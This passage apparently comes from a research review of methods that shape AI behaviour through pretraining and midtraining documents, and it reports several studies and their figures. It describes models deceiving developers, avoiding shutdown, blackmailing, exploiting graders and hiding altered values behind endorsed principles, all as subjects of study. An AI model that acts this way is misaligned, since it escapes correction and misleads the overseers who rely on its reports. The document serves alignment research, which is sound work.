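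Reversing the KL divergence replaces the geometric mean with an ordinary average. The combined reference then reports 49.5% of the time, and the optimal policy at β = 0.1 reports about 95% of the time. A program can sample from this average by picking one of the two models at random for each response, so about half the samples would contain a report. This would solve the search problem, but only because someone has already trained a model that reports. The average also includes any unwanted behaviour from either model.

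### Adding safe behaviour to pretraining

Developers can instead try to make the behaviour more common in the base model, and changing a tiny part of the pretraining text could make a large difference to what later fine-tuning achieves. Suppose a pretraining collection contains a million accounts of agents facing a faulty test, and only one ends in an honest report. Adding 2,800 accounts of honest reports would raise their share to about 0.28%. If the base model matched that rate, the optimal policy for reinforcement learning at β = 0.1 would report honestly 98% of the time instead of 2.2%.

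The idea of shaping behaviour during pretraining predates its use for AI agents. In a 2023 paper on pretraining with human preferences, Korbak and colleagues used control sequences, which mark what kind of text follows. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini and colleagues paraphrased undesirable text to put it in a better context. OpenAI cites both as examples of how undesirable data can be useful in training if it is presented properly. A model that has never seen bad conduct may be worse at recognizing and avoiding it.

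In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI changes how a model expects an AI to behave. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and longer documents in a final stage of pretraining called midtraining. One model trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs chose safe actions in one model's documents and unsafe actions in the other's.

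The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a safe action and an unsafe one, such as deceiving developers or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations from 2,671 of these questions. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect spread. All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. The table shows how often each model chose the unsafe action. The last two columns use the questions with matching documents.

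| Pretraining text | Base model, matched questions | Base model, other questions | After SFT and DPO | After SFT and DPO, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Unsafe AIs added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Safe AIs added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

Descriptions of safe AIs helped much more than removing discussion of AI, and the benefit extended to questions without matching documents. In the base model, the descriptions raised the odds of choosing the safe action by a factor of about 8. After SFT and DPO, without a special prompt, the factor fell to about 3.5.

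After SFT and DPO, the model trained on unsafe examples chose the unsafe action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may target bad conduct more easily when the model is already familiar with it.

A rate of 45% on two-option questions is close to guessing, so it is weak evidence that ordinary pretraining gives a model a preference for misconduct. The questions also test only which action a model selects, and these small models couldn't carry out long tasks. A factor of 8 would raise a one-in-a-million behaviour to only eight in a million, although the effect on very rare behaviour could differ.

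### Early or late in pretraining

Adding documents late is easier for developers because they can start from an existing base model. Tice and colleagues compared three schedules on the questions that had matching documents.

| When the safe examples appeared | Unsafe choices, base model | Unsafe choices after SFT and DPO | Average on seven capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45% | 35% | 0.49 |
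| Throughout pretraining | 9% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 0.47 |
| In 1 billion extra tokens at the end | 1% | 15% | 0.47 |

The documents introduced latest in training had the largest immediate effect, but much of it faded. The model trained on safe examples throughout finished best, by a small margin over the one trained on them only at the end. But training throughout used about 5.5 billion synthetic tokens, compared with about 500 million for each late schedule, so timing isn't the only difference.

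Capability scores fell by 2 to 4 percentage points on average. Tice and colleagues call this minimal, but some losses were larger. For the model with safe examples throughout, accuracy fell from 85% to 74% on an easy science test and from 66% to 55% on a test of physical common sense. They trained only one model per condition, so some of these differences may be random.

General stories about virtuous AIs helped these models much less than documents focused on high-stakes decisions. Stories were more useful in Anthropic's experiments, where Kutasov and colleagues combined stories about AIs behaving well with documents about Claude's constitution. After training on both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories concerned blackmail. Anthropic's stories explained why the characters acted as they did, and its models were larger, so either difference could account for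 the better result.

Documents that a model trains on before fine-tuning can also change what it learns from demonstrations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li and colleagues report that two models with identical fine-tuning can learn different values if those documents explain the demonstrated behaviour differently. They also varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000, and at every size, adding the documents reduced misconduct more than fine-tuning alone did.

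### How long does a good start last?

The tilt formula suggests that a starting advantage can last if safe and unsafe behaviour earn the same reward in later training. But if unsafe behaviour earns more, an eightfold advantage disappears once the difference in reward reaches β · ln 8, which is about 0.2 at β = 0.1 and 0.002 at β = 0.001. So when the penalty is weak, a grader that slightly favours unsafe behaviour can undo the advantage.

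Behaviour learned in pretraining may last through later training. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Ji and colleagues found in 2025 that further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining was far more robust. But Tice and colleagues found that safe examples in pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful advice, starts to behave badly in general.

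OpenAI tested the same kind of documents on a model similar in size to o4-mini. It trained one copy on about 340 million tokens describing safe AIs, another on a similar amount describing unsafe AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training. On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the copy trained on documents about safe AIs still did best, but by a smaller margin than in the original study.

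In more realistic conversations, the safe and unsafe documents usually had similar effects, and both copies did at least as well as the one with no extra documents. On agentic tasks, the three copies' averages did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning affected behaviour more than the documents did. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make AI misconduct more salient to a model, which may help it learn good behaviour later. The experiment is a stronger test of durability than the original study because it included heavy training for reasoning.

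Anthropic's result is more encouraging, since its better-aligned models stayed better aligned than the others during reinforcement learning. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it reinforced the alignment they started with. Kutasov and colleagues state that they don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit graders in environments that encourage it.

### A few conflicting examples

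*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when later data conflict with the earlier documents. Its models assigned crews to trading ships in an invented world. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and another described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crews. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both approaches gave the same answer.

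When the two approaches later disagreed, a 110-billion-parameter model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheaper crew reduced this to 13%. The model trained on the conflicting examples could still describe the charter accurately and endorsed it in conversation, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

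The result is less surprising given that the other 98% of the examples fitted both approaches equally well, so only the 164 conflicting examples gave a reason to prefer either. If those had equal effects, each needed to change the odds by only about 2.5% to produce the fall from 90% to 13%.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a 26-billion-parameter model, the charter documents raised compliance by 34 percentage points after SFT on the ambiguous tasks, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same tasks without written reasoning. When the model did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheaper crew.

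Another experiment tested rules that the fine-tuning data never demonstrated. The charter documents raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains shrank when the documents described those rules without showing anyone following them. Developers who want agents to report faulty tests should therefore include examples of agents doing so, even in pretraining documents. Baines and colleagues mostly ran each condition once and in simple artificial settings, and acknowledge that frontier laboratories may have better methods.

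Geodesic Research, where Tice and colleagues did their work, has centred its 2026 agenda on durability. It thinks long reinforcement learning for capabilities is likely to cause misalignment that may be hard to correct afterwards. Its researchers want starting models that rarely produce misaligned reasoning and that resist learning it or carrying it into new situations. They write that the field has not yet seriously tested how far a good starting point can achieve this. They have begun to recreate the full training sequence on large open models, from midtraining through SFT to reinforcement learning on agent tasks.

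### Confining bad behaviour to a marked mode

Geodesic has also tried to limit how far bad behaviour spreads if training does reward it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) added a new token to a 120-billion-parameter model's vocabulary. The researchers then trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents describing AIs that behave badly when this token marks a special mode, but behave well otherwise. When they later trained the model on harmful advice, they included the token in the prompt. They hoped the model would associate the bad advice with the special mode and not with its ordinary behaviour.

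After SFT on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, the model gave harmful advice in response to 21% of similar questions when tested without the token, compared with 49% for a model without the special midtraining. On broader tests of misconduct, the rates were 17% and 41%. Useful behaviours in the same data, such as answering in German, still carried over to ordinary use.

The method also worked in some reinforcement learning runs that rewarded dangerous advice. Without protection, misconduct rose almost to its maximum. When the documents covered several kinds of misconduct, it stayed low outside the marked mode in every run of the simplest version. Narrower sets of documents were less reliable.

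However, telling the SFT model that it was in "quarantine mode" raised harmful advice from 21% to 51%, even without the new token. A simpler method instructs the model to give harmful advice during the bad training and removes the instruction afterwards. It did better on similar questions and about as well on the broader tests. More documents didn't reliably help. In a separate series of models, raising the amount from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens increased harmful advice from 26% to 38%. O'Brien and colleagues also found that settings chosen for the 120-billion-parameter model failed at 30 billion and gave mixed results at 550 billion, so developers would have to tune and test the method again for each new base model.
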